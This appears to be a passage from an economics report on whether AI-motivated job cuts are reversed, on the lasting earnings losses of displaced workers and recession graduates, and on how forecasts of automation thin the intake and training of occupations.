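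Which of the two it was matters a great deal for reversal. Suppose a retailer cuts 500 jobs because its sales have fallen and tells investors that AI will do the work. Two years later nobody believes AI can do it, but sales are still low and the jobs have not come back. As with offshoring at PwC, this is not hysteresis, because the cause of the cut never went away. The retailer would rehire without any help once its customers returned, and a grant to rebuild the team would pay it to employ people it has no work for.

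Real cases probably have mixed causes. High interest rates might force a company to cut 5% of its jobs, and it might make those cuts in customer support rather than marketing because of its view of AI. If the company later lost faith in AI, it would regret where it had cut, but it would still need to employ 5% fewer people, so rehiring in support could mean dismissing people in marketing.

Other companies cut jobs to pay for AI. Angelo reports that Microsoft and Meta, which are spending heavily on AI infrastructure, have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash. AI is a cause of these cuts even though no software has replaced the workers. If expectations for AI fell, the companies would presumably spend less on it, but they could just as well use the savings to repay debt or buy back shares as to hire.

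### Companies that changed their minds

*What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes the two most prominent reversals, at the Swedish payments company Klarna and the carmaker Ford. Klarna began recruiting human customer-service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on an AI chatbot to cut costs. In June 2026 Ford said it had "hired or promoted" 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools performed worse than it had expected.

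Ford's figure of 350 includes engineers it promoted, who already worked there, so it is not a count of people who came back or of jobs Ford added. Ford still credits AI with part of its improvement in quality. It seems to have concluded that the software needed experienced people alongside it, not that it should abandon the software.

Klarna and Ford show how employers react when AI they already use fails, which is not a clean test of how they react when a forecast fails. Klarna's chatbot was already dealing with customers and Ford's tools were already checking its work, so both companies could find out from day-to-day operations that they had misjudged what existing AI could do. A company that stops taking trainees because of what it expects AI to do in 2029 gets no such warning. Its remaining staff cope for the time being, and it can go on believing the forecast until 2029. Companies that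 acted on a distant forecast would therefore probably take longer to change course.

Bussewitz notes that it is hard to know how common reversals are. The figure that has attracted most attention comes from SHL, a British company that sells tests for assessing job applicants and employees. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), the polling company Propeller Insights ran the survey online with 2,036 employed adults, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in Britain, and nearly one in five of the Americans said that an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. The headline of Hong's *'AI rebounding'* (2026) instead puts the share at nearly 20% of only those American workers whom AI had replaced.

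Which version is correct matters a great deal. The United States has about 170 million workers, so if the first version held for the whole country, more than 30 million Americans would have lost a job to AI and been invited back. Challenger counted about 120,000 layoffs attributed to AI between 2023 and April 2026. That count misses employers who announce nothing or give another reason, but it is hard to believe that it misses more than 99% of cases. Either the respondents used "replaced" very loosely, perhaps for the loss of a few tasks, or the second version is right and the result is based on a smaller group of people.

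In both versions, the sample biases the result towards reversal. SHL surveyed only people who now have jobs, so it left out anyone who lost a job to AI and is still looking for work, but could include people who had gone back to their old employer. Workers who were not asked back are therefore likely to be underrepresented.

Surveys of employers avoid that problem but have others. HCAMag cites research by Careerminds, which sells support for dismissed workers, on employers that had cut roles for AI. Nearly a third had refilled between 25% and 50% of those roles, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half. If every employer had cut the same number of roles, between about 26% and 60% of all the cut roles would have been refilled, depending on where employers fell within their ranges.

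TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports a lower rate from some studies, in which roughly a third of companies that had tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Sources often report the two together, but a company can regret a cut for years and still find it too expensive to reverse, as the band of inaction implies. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites Forrester's estimate that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester also expects employers to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, by hiring offshore or at lower wages. Because the first figure measures current regret and the second is a prediction, neither should be added to the Careerminds figures as if it measured completed rehiring.

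Some hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and healthcare told Robert Half, a staffing firm, that they had cut jobs and then hired people to do the same or similar work. They said the roles needed human oversight and skills such as managing client relationships. This is plausible, but Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and SHL earns money when companies assess employees or candidates, so both have an interest in persuading employers that they cut too deeply. Their surveys show that reversals happen in several industries, but are weak evidence of how often.

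Payroll records or job histories would be much better evidence. They could show whether a worker returned to the same employer, how long it took and what the new job paid, and they would include people who were never rehired. Researchers would still have to work out which dismissals were related to AI, but they would not depend on an employer's memory or on who happened to answer an online questionnaire.

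### What came back

Suppose a company dismisses 100 support workers in Leeds and two years later hires 50 people in Manila to do part of the same work for lower pay. In a survey like the one by Careerminds, the company would count as having refilled half of the roles. Customers may get nearly the service they had before. But the company has not rehired any of the original workers or restored any support jobs in Leeds.

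Most of the reported reversals restored jobs, but it is often unclear how many of the same people returned. Klarna recruited customer-service staff, who may not have worked there before. Robert Half's hiring managers spoke of people doing the same or similar work, which could include newcomers. Bussewitz reports that some companies have rehired workers they had laid off. Rehiring is most likely where those workers have knowledge that a newcomer would take years to learn, as with Ford's veteran engineers. However, Ford has not said how many of its 350 were former employees, other recruits or promotions.

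Forrester expects many of the returning jobs to pay less, while in SHL's survey 51% of returning workers said they would want a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted assurances about job security and 40% wanted to know exactly how the employer would use AI in their role. These findings are compatible, since workers may not get what they ask for, and pay may rise for some and fall for others. An engineer who alone understands a production line can insist on a rise, while a company that needs 50 people to answer routine questions can look for cheaper ones abroad. A firm might also ask its old staff back, dislike their terms and hire someone else, which would fill the post without rehiring the person who lost it.

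Better pay would not necessarily restore the old relationship either. Among the Americans in SHL's survey, 30% wanted an apology or some acknowledgement from the company's leaders. Workers who ask for promises about job security have presumably stopped taking it for granted. An employer that once kept good people on moderate wages because the job felt safe may now have to pay them more to make up for the lost security, or lose them to competitors.

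All of these surveys also miss much of the adaptation to AI, because they cover layoffs, while executives expected about two-thirds of AI's reduction in employment to come from reduced hiring. A company that never filled a post has nobody to rehire, and if it starts hiring again, surveys of rehiring will not count the new recruits. Companies might reverse hiring freezes more often than layoffs, since doing so is cheaper and requires no admission of error. These reversals are also less complete, because they do nothing for the people who applied during the freeze.

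Klarna and Ford were each disappointed with their own tools while AI was improving rapidly and other companies were still cutting staff, which left experienced people looking for work. If thousands of companies instead lost confidence in AI at the same time, they would compete for the same accountants, support managers and engineers. Some would have to pay much more than they had planned, and others would leave jobs unfilled. Falling expectations might also lower share prices and tighten credit, leaving companies with less money for hiring when they most wanted to hire.

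A stall could also make rehiring more likely, because companies would no longer be waiting for the next model and executives would find it less embarrassing to reverse their cuts. A chief executive who rehires while competitors are still praising AI has to explain a mistake, but if competitors are rehiring too, the executive can blame a forecast that everyone believed. Reversals could therefore be either more or less common in a stall than they have been so far.

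## Lasting earnings losses after a lost job or a bad start

A company that dismisses a claims handler because of a forecast about AI can refill the post two years later, but the claims handler may have taken a worse-paid job and still be in it after ten years. Economists call such lasting harm to earnings or employment "scarring". They have studied it for decades among displaced workers, people who lose established jobs because of a layoff or closure rather than their own performance. Findings on what causes the loss help estimate how much of it a worker would recover if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

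### How economists measure the loss

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs to estimate what displaced workers would have earned. They needed this comparison because a displaced worker's pay would probably have changed even without the layoff. Their data came from Pennsylvania administrative records, which covered quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 and identified each worker's employer. Everyone in the sample had spent at least six years with the same firm. The main results concern workers who left firms where employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak, because a firm that cuts that many jobs is probably not just removing its weakest staff.

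In simplified form, their model is

earnings(i, t) = a(i) + g(t) + b·X(i, t) + d(k) + error.

Here a(i) is worker i's usual level of earnings, g(t) is the effect of quarter t on everyone's pay, and X(i, t) is the worker's age and sex. The term d(k) applies only to displaced workers, and k is the number of quarters since they lost their jobs. A plot of d(k) against k shows the gap between what they earned and what they would otherwise have earned.

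In Pennsylvania, displaced workers' earnings began to fall behind about three years before the layoff. Six years after it, they were still earning 25% less than they would have without the layoff, and the gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. The estimated loss would have been nearly 50% smaller if Jacobson and colleagues had used only the last year before the layoff as their baseline, because pay was already falling by then.

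Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, applied the method to American social-security records from 1974 to 2008. They followed men aged 50 or under who had been in their job for at least three years and whose employer had at least 50 staff before losing 30% or more of them. Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less in the first year than they otherwise would have, and men who lost them in an expansion earned 25% less. Between 10 and 20 years later, the gap was still 15% to 20% for men who lost their jobs in a recession and about 10% for those who lost them in an expansion.

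Davis and von Wachter added up the men's earnings losses over 20 years, discounting them to present value at 5% a year. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of pre-layoff earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

| Unemployment rate in the year of the job loss | Loss, in years of earlier earnings | Loss, as a share of expected earnings over 20 years |
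|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

These totals are partly extrapolations, because Davis and von Wachter assumed that after the tenth year every group's losses shrank at the same rate. The pattern still suggests that the timing of a layoff can matter as much as the reason for it. Workers laid off because of a bad forecast about AI while unemployment was low may lose less than workers laid off in a slump after AI stalls, even if the second group's employer made no forecast about AI.

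People who keep a job for years may be more capable or luckier than those who lose one, so comparing the two groups could exaggerate the loss. Davis and von Wachter report that the estimate falls by about a quarter if the comparison group also includes people who quit or who lost their jobs in smaller layoffs. They also discuss a test of whether the estimates are inflated because firms dismiss their weaker workers. It compares everyone at firms that had mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms, so it does not matter whom the firms chose. The estimated losses are very similar. In Pennsylvania, comparing displaced workers only with colleagues who stayed at the same firm reduced the estimated loss by about 20%, but that comparison leaves out any harm the colleagues suffered. Differences between the workers might justify reducing the estimates by a quarter, which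 would still leave a loss of more than a year's pay for workers displaced in an average year.

A bigger problem with applying the method to AI is that it depends on mass layoffs, whereas a Gartner analyst described the cuts at companies trying out AI as small and one-off. In Pennsylvania, people who left firms without a mass layoff saw their earnings fall only half as far as those who lost jobs in mass layoffs, and recover within three to five years. But that group includes people who left voluntarily, so its losses probably understate those of people who were dismissed. A company that dismisses 3% of its staff can also choose whom to dismiss, and other employers may hold that against the people it chose. Losses from AI-related cuts could therefore be smaller than those in the table, but not necessarily as small as those at the Pennsylvania firms without a mass layoff.

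### Sources of the loss

A displaced worker may lose a job that suited her unusually well, which economists call a good match. She may also lose an employer that paid all its workers more than its competitors did. Her skills may be worth little outside her old occupation. Further job losses often follow the first. Davis and von Wachter cite evidence that displaced workers have less stable employment for up to ten years.

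Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, used state records of both hours and earnings to study people who lost long-held jobs in Washington State between 2008 and 2010. In the first year, nearly all of their lost earnings came from working fewer hours. After five years, they earned 16% less than comparable workers, and about 70% of that gap came from lower hourly pay.

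To explain the lower pay, Lachowska and colleagues estimated each employer's pay premium from workers who changed jobs. If workers' pay typically rises by 5% when they join a firm and falls by 5% when they leave, the firm's premium is about 5%. The value of a match between a worker and a firm is how much more she earned there than her usual pay and the firm's premium would predict. Lost matches explained 57% of the fall in hourly pay, and lost premiums explained 17%. The remaining 26% could reflect lost seniority or a stigma attached to the layoff. Seven in ten of the displaced workers had moved to employers with premiums at least as high as their old employers', and those workers still took large pay cuts.

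In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) found instead that displaced workers in Germany had lasting wage losses mainly because they moved to lower-paying firms. In the 2022 version of the paper, losing the former employer's pay premium explains about 75% of the fall in wages. Workers from the lowest-paying fifth of workplaces lost no premium and had no lasting fall in wages, whereas those from the highest-paying fifth lost more than 10%.

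The results differ partly because displaced workers in Germany more often came from high-paying workplaces and so had more to lose. When Schmieder and colleagues recalculated their result with Washington's mix of job moves, the share of losses due to premiums fell from 75% to about 50%. With the German mix, Washington's share rose from about 15% to just over 30%. The depth of the 2008 recession may explain some of the remaining gap. The German result may be the better guide for someone who loses a job at a high-paying employer, such as a bank or a large technology company, and the American one for someone who loses an ordinary office job.

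Huckfeldt (2021), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, traces the loss to changes of occupation. Among displaced American workers, those who found work in their old occupation recovered within four years. Those who switched initially lost two to three times as much and still earned markedly less ten years later. But people may switch because nobody in their old occupation would hire them, in which case part of the difference would have existed anyway. Schmieder and colleagues found that changing occupation lowers earnings largely because it goes together with moving to a lower-paying firm.

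Braxton and Taska (2023) give the explanation closest to the worry about AI in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*. They used the skills listed in nearly all online job ads to measure how fast each occupation was changing, and concluded that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. A typist who loses her job, for example, may find that typing jobs now require software skills she lacks, and move to a lower-paid occupation where her existing skills are still useful. In a summary of the same title, they add that workers leaving the occupations most exposed to technological change drive the result.

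These percentages shouldn't be added together, because the typist might leave her occupation, join a lower-paying firm and find the new job a poor fit in one move, and each team would attribute much of her loss to the cause it measured. The estimates still lead to different advice about how to help her. Retraining would do the most good if her loss comes mainly from outdated skills, and help finding a better employer would do the most good if it comes mainly from the premium.

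### What changes if the forecast was wrong

None of these researchers separated layoffs that the employer later had reason to regret from the rest, so any answer has to be inferred from the sources of the loss. When the claims handler is laid off, she loses her match with her employer and the pay premium it offered, whether or not AI ever learns to do her job. If AI does take over the work, few employers will pay for her knowledge of claims, but if AI stalls, insurers will still need people who have it. By this argument, a layoff based on a mistaken forecast does less lasting harm than one based on a correct forecast, but still does a good deal.

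A study by Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, reported in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026), provides a rough check. They followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations and identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. In the ten years after workers lost jobs in those occupations, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

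Mei and Rindels chose the occupations with hindsight, so a forecast that they would decline would have been right. The other displaced workers, whose occupations were more stable, are a better guide to what happens when such a forecast is wrong. They fell about 5 points behind people who had never lost a job. That would mean about half of the loss occurs whether or not the technology arrives and the other half only if it does, which is close to Braxton and Taska's 45%.

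The split is uncertain in both directions. Comparing displaced workers with people who never lose a job, an unusually fortunate group, overstates the earnings lost in an ordinary layoff. But pay in declining occupations might have grown slowly even for people who kept their jobs, in which case the extra 5 points overstate the harm from being displaced by technology.

Suppose the claims handler earned £40,000 and, if the forecast was right, losing her job costs her £6,000 a year for 20 years. Of that £6,000, £2,400 comes from skills that no employer will now pay for, £2,000 from the lost match, £1,200 from the lost premium and £400 from later spells of unemployment. At a 5% discount rate, the total loss has a present value of about £78,500, or nearly two years of her old pay.

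If AI stalls instead, insurers might realise after five years that they still need claims handlers, and she might return to the occupation with a new employer. She then regains £2,400 a year for the remaining 15 years, worth about £20,500 in present value, and her total loss falls to £58,000. Her skills account for 40% of the annual loss, but recovering their value removes only 26% of the total because she has already gone without it for five years. Returning after one year would have removed 37%. If outdated skills cost her only £600 a year and the premium correspondingly more, as the German research might suggest, returning after five years would save her only about £5,100.

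The example assumes that she can go back. While every insurer believes the forecast, her skills are worth as little as if it were true, and she probably has to change occupation, which led to lasting losses in Huckfeldt's data. She may also spend longer out of work. In Germany, displaced workers who found a job immediately had a modest pay cut that mostly disappeared, while those with long gaps had larger cuts that lasted. If only her employer believes the forecast, she can take her skills to a competitor and may recover within a few years. The number of employers who believe the forecast, and how long they believe it, could therefore affect her more than whether it is right.

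Her old skills may also not be quite enough when she returns. A stall would leave existing AI in place, and insurers would have reorganised claims handling around it while she was away. Their job advertisements might ask for two years' experience with software she has never seen. In Braxton and Taska's account, new requirements like this push displaced workers out of their occupations. A stall would prevent further requirements but leave the existing ones in place.

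The argument is also too pessimistic in one way, because if her old employer takes her back, she can recover the match and the premium too. This can happen only if the forecast was wrong, since an employer whose software does the work has no reason to rehire her. Even then, she might not get her old salary or seniority. If she returns quickly on her old terms, she might have almost no lasting loss, but if she returns after five years on a beginner's pay, most of the loss would remain.

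### Who can afford to wait

A worker with savings can hold out for a job in her own occupation until employers change their minds, while one without savings may have to take the first job available. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to identify the workers least able to manage a change of job. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, which measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up and doesn't forecast job losses. They also ranked them by four characteristics of their workers: savings, age, how easily their skills transfer to growing occupations, and the population density where they work.

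Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, report that 37.1 million Americans were in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, while 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, were in occupations in the bottom quarter for that capacity. Most of these 6.1 million do clerical and administrative work, about 86% are women, and they are most concentrated in smaller cities, including college towns and state capitals.

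The figure of 6.1 million counts workers who would be vulnerable if displaced, and many of them may never be. It is also based on occupations, so it counts an office clerk with a large inheritance the same as one with debts. Manning and colleagues warn that their evidence comes mainly from local layoffs and may be a poor guide if AI affects many related occupations at once. A widely shared forecast would do the most damage in that situation, because a dismissed payroll clerk could not become a receptionist if employers had stopped hiring receptionists too.

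If a forecast fails, one part of the ranking can be backwards. A court clerk whose skills are useful only in courts has the most to lose if AI takes over the work, but also the most to regain if it does not. In that case, her savings would matter more than the breadth of her skills, because they determine whether she is still looking for court work when the courts start hiring again.

It is harder to tell how age affects these losses. Mei and Rindels found that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others displaced by technology, because they changed occupations more easily and moved into more skilled work. In Davis and von Wachter's figures, whether younger men lost more than older men depends on the measure. Men in their twenties lost the equivalent of 2.1 years of their earlier earnings on average, compared with 1.8 years for men in their forties. As a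 share of what they could have expected to earn, the younger men lost 9.8% and the older men 15.9%. The measures differ because a man of 25 has low pay and many years of rises ahead of him, so a modest share of his future earnings is a large multiple of his current salary.

In the Goldman study, people who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their jobs had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the next decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. Mei and Rindels, quoted by CNN (2026), wrote that retrained workers tended to move into jobs that complement technology. Some of the retrained workers' advantage may reflect the determination of people who sign up for courses. Retraining for a different occupation could be a mistake after a false alarm about AI, since the worker would have paid for training to leave an occupation that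 was about to start hiring again. Courses in using existing AI within the old occupation carry less of that risk because they would be useful whether or not AI kept improving.

### People who never got the first job

The studies of displaced workers leave out people who were never hired. The closest evidence on them comes from students who graduated in recessions. Researchers track the earnings gap between these graduates and those who graduated in better years as both groups get older.

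*The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (Kahn, 2010) followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point of unemployment in the year they graduated, they earned 6% to 7% less at first and still about 2.5% less 15 years later. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found smaller and shorter losses among Canadian men. A recession that raised unemployment by 5 points reduced their initial earnings by about 9%. The loss halved within five years and was gone by the tenth year. The Canadian study gives the more reliable estimate of the average loss because it used administrative records for far more people than Kahn's survey covered.

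Some people may never recover, even when average earnings do. In the Canadian data, graduates with the best prospects soon moved to better employers, while some of those with the weakest prospects had lasting losses. *Unlucky Cohorts* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2019) extended the research to Americans at all levels of education who started work between 1976 and 2015. The losses again lasted for about a decade and were larger for non-white entrants and for people who had not finished high school.

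Students can stay at university when jobs are scarce, so those who graduate in a recession may not be typical. Kahn therefore predicted the unemployment rate at graduation from each person's year of birth, which nobody can change. Schwandt and von Wachter similarly used year and state of birth. The earnings losses remained in both cases.

Huckfeldt cites research that attributes much of recession graduates' earnings loss to starting in a lower-paying occupation, and the Canadian graduates caught up largely by moving to better firms. Someone who missed a traineeship because of a mistaken forecast about AI could catch up the same way, if employers will later consider a 27-year-old for a job they usually give to 22-year-olds. While the rest of the economy is healthy, she may also find decent work in another field and lose less income than a recession graduate would. But she could then recover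 her earnings without ever entering the profession she trained for.

Even when the annual gap closes, the earlier losses remain. A graduate who would have earned £30,000 a year but starts 9% below that loses about £14,900 in all, or about half a year's starting pay, if the gap narrows steadily to nothing over ten years. Her annual earnings show persistence without hysteresis, but the £14,900 loss is permanent unless she later earns more than she otherwise would have.

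Older displaced workers may retire before their annual gap closes. A man who loses his job at 50 in a recession and retires at 65 could still be earning 15% less in his final year of work than if he had kept his job. Davis and von Wachter also cite research showing that death rates among men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s rose by up to 100% in the years immediately afterwards. If the smaller increase seen later lasted for the rest of the men's lives, they would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. Pennsylvania was hit unusually hard, and Davis and von Wachter expect smaller effects in most other places.

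## Fewer entrants and lost skills in occupations expected to be automated

A graduate who gives up on accountancy because of a forecast about AI may eventually earn as much in another career, but accountancy still has one fewer entrant. Occupations lose entrants when employers stop hiring beginners and when young people stop applying. If the forecast proves wrong, an occupation can recover only if young people want to enter it again and someone is able to train them.

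### Higher pay before the technology arrives

In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024) model an occupation threatened by a new technology. In every period, there is the same chance that the technology will arrive and permanently reduce demand for the occupation's workers. People choose an occupation at the start of the first half of their working lives and may be unable to leave it in the second half.

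Suppose other jobs pay £30,000 a year throughout a career. Truck driving also pays £30,000 now, but there is an even chance that self-driving trucks will cut its pay to £20,000 for the second half of a new worker's career. She would expect to average £27,500 a year as a driver, so she chooses another job. To match the other jobs, driving has to pay £33,333 now. Its expected pay in the second half of her career is then £26,667, so she can expect to average £30,000 over the whole career. Cavounidis and colleagues call the extra £3,333 an obsolescence rent.

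Employers still need as many drivers as before, so when fewer young people join, drivers become scarce and pay rises until enough people will accept the risk of losing the job to automation. The occupation therefore shrinks and pays more before the technology has replaced anyone.

The occupation's workforce also ages. A worker who can switch jobs halfway through his career already knows whether the technology has arrived. If it has not, he can earn £33,333 for the rest of his working life at no risk. Older drivers therefore have more reason to stay, and some older people move in from other jobs. If the technology arrives, pay falls sharply, at first below its new long-run level, because too many people cannot leave.

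If everyone could change occupation freely at any time, the threat of automation would have no effect, because a driver could leave when self-driving trucks arrived. The threat should therefore matter most in occupations that take years to learn and whose skills are of little use elsewhere.

### Teamsters, office work and trucks

Teamsters drove horse-drawn wagons. Cavounidis and colleagues date the teamsters' period of dread from about 1910 to 1919. At its start, the United States had only about 10,000 registered motor trucks. The number of male teamsters fell from about 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920, then to 178,000 by 1930. Men aged 20 in 1910 were about 66% as likely to become teamsters over the next decade as men aged 20 in 1900 had been, while the oldest men became more likely to enter the occupation than before. General labourers, the comparison group, showed no similar age pattern.

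By 1919 teamsters' wages had risen about 8% relative to similar trades, and a year later they dropped by about 20%. The First World War could explain the rise, since armies need haulage, though railway freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920 apart from a dip in 1919. The wage figures are union rates from only five cities and begin in 1913, so the evidence on ageing, which comes from full censuses, is stronger. An earlier version of *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) found similar ageing among dressmakers and hat makers before factory-made clothing displaced them, but had no wage data for either trade.

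For a modern test, Cavounidis and colleagues used Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation. From 2005 to 2019, employment grew about 3.5% a year more slowly in an occupation rated certain to be taken over than in one rated at no risk, while earnings grew about 0.4% a year faster and the workforce aged faster. Some of the high-risk occupations may already have been losing work to computers, but the pattern persisted when the researchers included only occupations that had grown until 2013 and had not shrunk much afterwards. The faster growth in pay suggests that workers were staying away, because pay should have fallen if employers had simply needed fewer of them.

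Their evidence on today's truck drivers is mixed. Between 2005–06 and 2015–18, men aged 30 to 45 became much less likely to enter trucking than comparable occupations. Men under 30 did not, although the model predicts that the youngest will be the most reluctant.

Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, found a clearer response by comparing New York postal areas by the strength of their residents' Facebook ties to places where robotaxis were being tested. People with stronger ties were likelier to hear about self-driving cars. Where ties were one standard deviation stronger, the share of commercial driving licences fell by 0.23 percentage points, or 9% of the average. Among the young it fell by 0.41 points. Ties to cities without large-scale testing had no significant effect, and neither local delivery drivers nor bus drivers showed a similar response. This is good evidence that people avoid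 an occupation because of a technology that has not yet replaced anyone in it. Salman's national estimate of 180,000 fewer drivers is less certain because it extrapolates from differences between neighbourhoods.

### If the technology never comes

Cavounidis and colleagues do not model a threat of automation that goes away, but their equations imply that the occupation would return to its old size and pay once young people stopped expecting the technology, because employers' demand never changed. The model has only one such steady state, so the effects of the threat would persist for a time but would not be permanent, which means there is no hysteresis.

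High pay alone would not bring young people back. They stayed away during the scare, when pay was already high, because they doubted it would last. Once they stopped worrying, they would be drawn by pay of £33,333, which is £3,333 more than other jobs pay, and would keep joining until the premium had gone. The people who took the risk during the scare would keep their jobs but lose the extra pay.

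A stall would probably reduce the fear without ending it. If young people put the chance of self-driving trucks arriving at 10% instead of 50%, driving would need to pay only about £30,530 to attract them, so most of the effect would disappear. But people can keep expecting a technology after many missed deadlines. Cavounidis and colleagues remark that self-driving trucks seem to have been "five years away" for a decade.

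Fear of automation could also help cause it. Salman suggests that if workers avoid an occupation, labour costs rise, which gives firms more reason to automate it. If AI stopped improving, firms could buy only existing systems, but higher wages might make some of those worth buying. Young people who later decided to enter the occupation would then find fewer jobs.

The model also makes recovery look easier than it is, because beginners in it are as productive as veterans and need no training. This simplification is acceptable for jobs like driving a wagon, but not for jobs like auditing a bank.

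### The gap in young people's employment

The best recent data on young workers show their employment falling in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

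Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the whole sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in exposed ones, so the 19% figure does not mean that a fifth of young people are out of work.

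Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation shrank the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may be hurting graduates, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. Exposed occupations also grew by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, so the first 13 points of their later 30-point decline only reversed that growth. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say they do not know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

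Like employers' announcements, these data don't show whether employers are responding to what AI can do now or to what they expect it to do later. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do those tasks, which suggests that present capability matters. But an employer acting on a forecast would probably cut hiring in the same occupations.

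Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not would not solve this, because firms without AI may also be holding back hiring in anticipation of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the difficulties.

Starting pay might show whether employers or young people are holding back. It should rise in exposed occupations if young people are avoiding them, as it did for the teamsters, and fall if employers want fewer recruits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between exposure and young recruits' starting pay. Both could be happening at once, which would hide the effect, or pay could be slow to adjust. The records also leave out bonuses and shares. If both sides have pulled back and only employers come to expect less automation, they would advertise jobs that too few people had trained for.

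### The arithmetic of a missing cohort

An occupation of 30,000 people with 30-year careers would have about 1,000 people start and 1,000 retire each year. If a forecast of automation halved the intake for five years, the occupation would end up 2,500 people short, or 8.3% of its workforce. If employers then abandoned the forecast but had room for only 100 trainees a year above the usual 1,000, they would need 25 years to fill the gap.

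Restoring the normal intake without extra trainees would take only slightly longer. The half-sized cohorts start to retire 30 years after the cut began. Only 500 people then leave each year while 1,000 join, so the gap closes by year 35. The extra trainees are still worthwhile because they halve the total loss, from 75,000 years of work to 37,500.

The shortage of senior people is worse and comes later. The occupation would normally have 20,000 people with at least ten years' experience. Fifteen years after the cut began, it has 17,500, a shortfall of 12.5%, and none of the extra trainees has ten years' experience yet. An employer that looked only at the total workforce would see a smaller shortage that was already shrinking.

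Mid-career entry can shorten the recovery. If 150 experienced people a year also join from related occupations, the gap closes in ten years instead of 25. The behaviour of older teamsters suggests that such people respond to better pay. But if each has only 15 years of work left, they retire before the missing recruits would have, and part of the gap reopens. Existing staff could also cover all 2,500 places by retiring two and a half years later, for as long as they were willing.

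Recovery time therefore depends heavily on the occupation. A sales team can recruit people from almost any professional background, but a hospital cannot retrain an experienced accountant as an anaesthetist in a few months.

### Who pays for training

Employers may take on few extra trainees because training takes senior staff's time and a trained junior can leave for a competitor. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms still train juniors because juniors do profitable work while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI does the review, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

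In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo work out when training remains worthwhile. AI raises the skill level a beginner must reach before she is more useful than the software, and it may also raise what a fully trained person can produce with its help. They compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, or about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training is no longer guaranteed to be as profitable, the training period shortens, and further advances in AI can end the career path.

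Suppose a novice who barely outperforms AI produces £40,000 of work a year and an expert produces £120,000. The ratio of expert to novice output is 3, which is high enough to sustain training. If better AI raises the novice's output to £60,000 but leaves the expert's unchanged, the ratio falls to 2. If it also raises the expert's output to £180,000, the ratio returns to 3. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) quotes Rayo calling these opposing effects "a race between the two".

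AI could stop improving at a point where it does junior work well but senior work badly. Firms would then need senior people indefinitely but would have lost the junior work that usually pays for training them. Further progress might make experts more productive, so that training them was worth the expense again, or it might let AI do the senior work too, making a shortage of senior people matter less. In either case, firms could have more senior-level expertise available than if AI had stalled at junior level. But progress could also raise the lowest level of performance without raising the highest, which would make training even less attractive.

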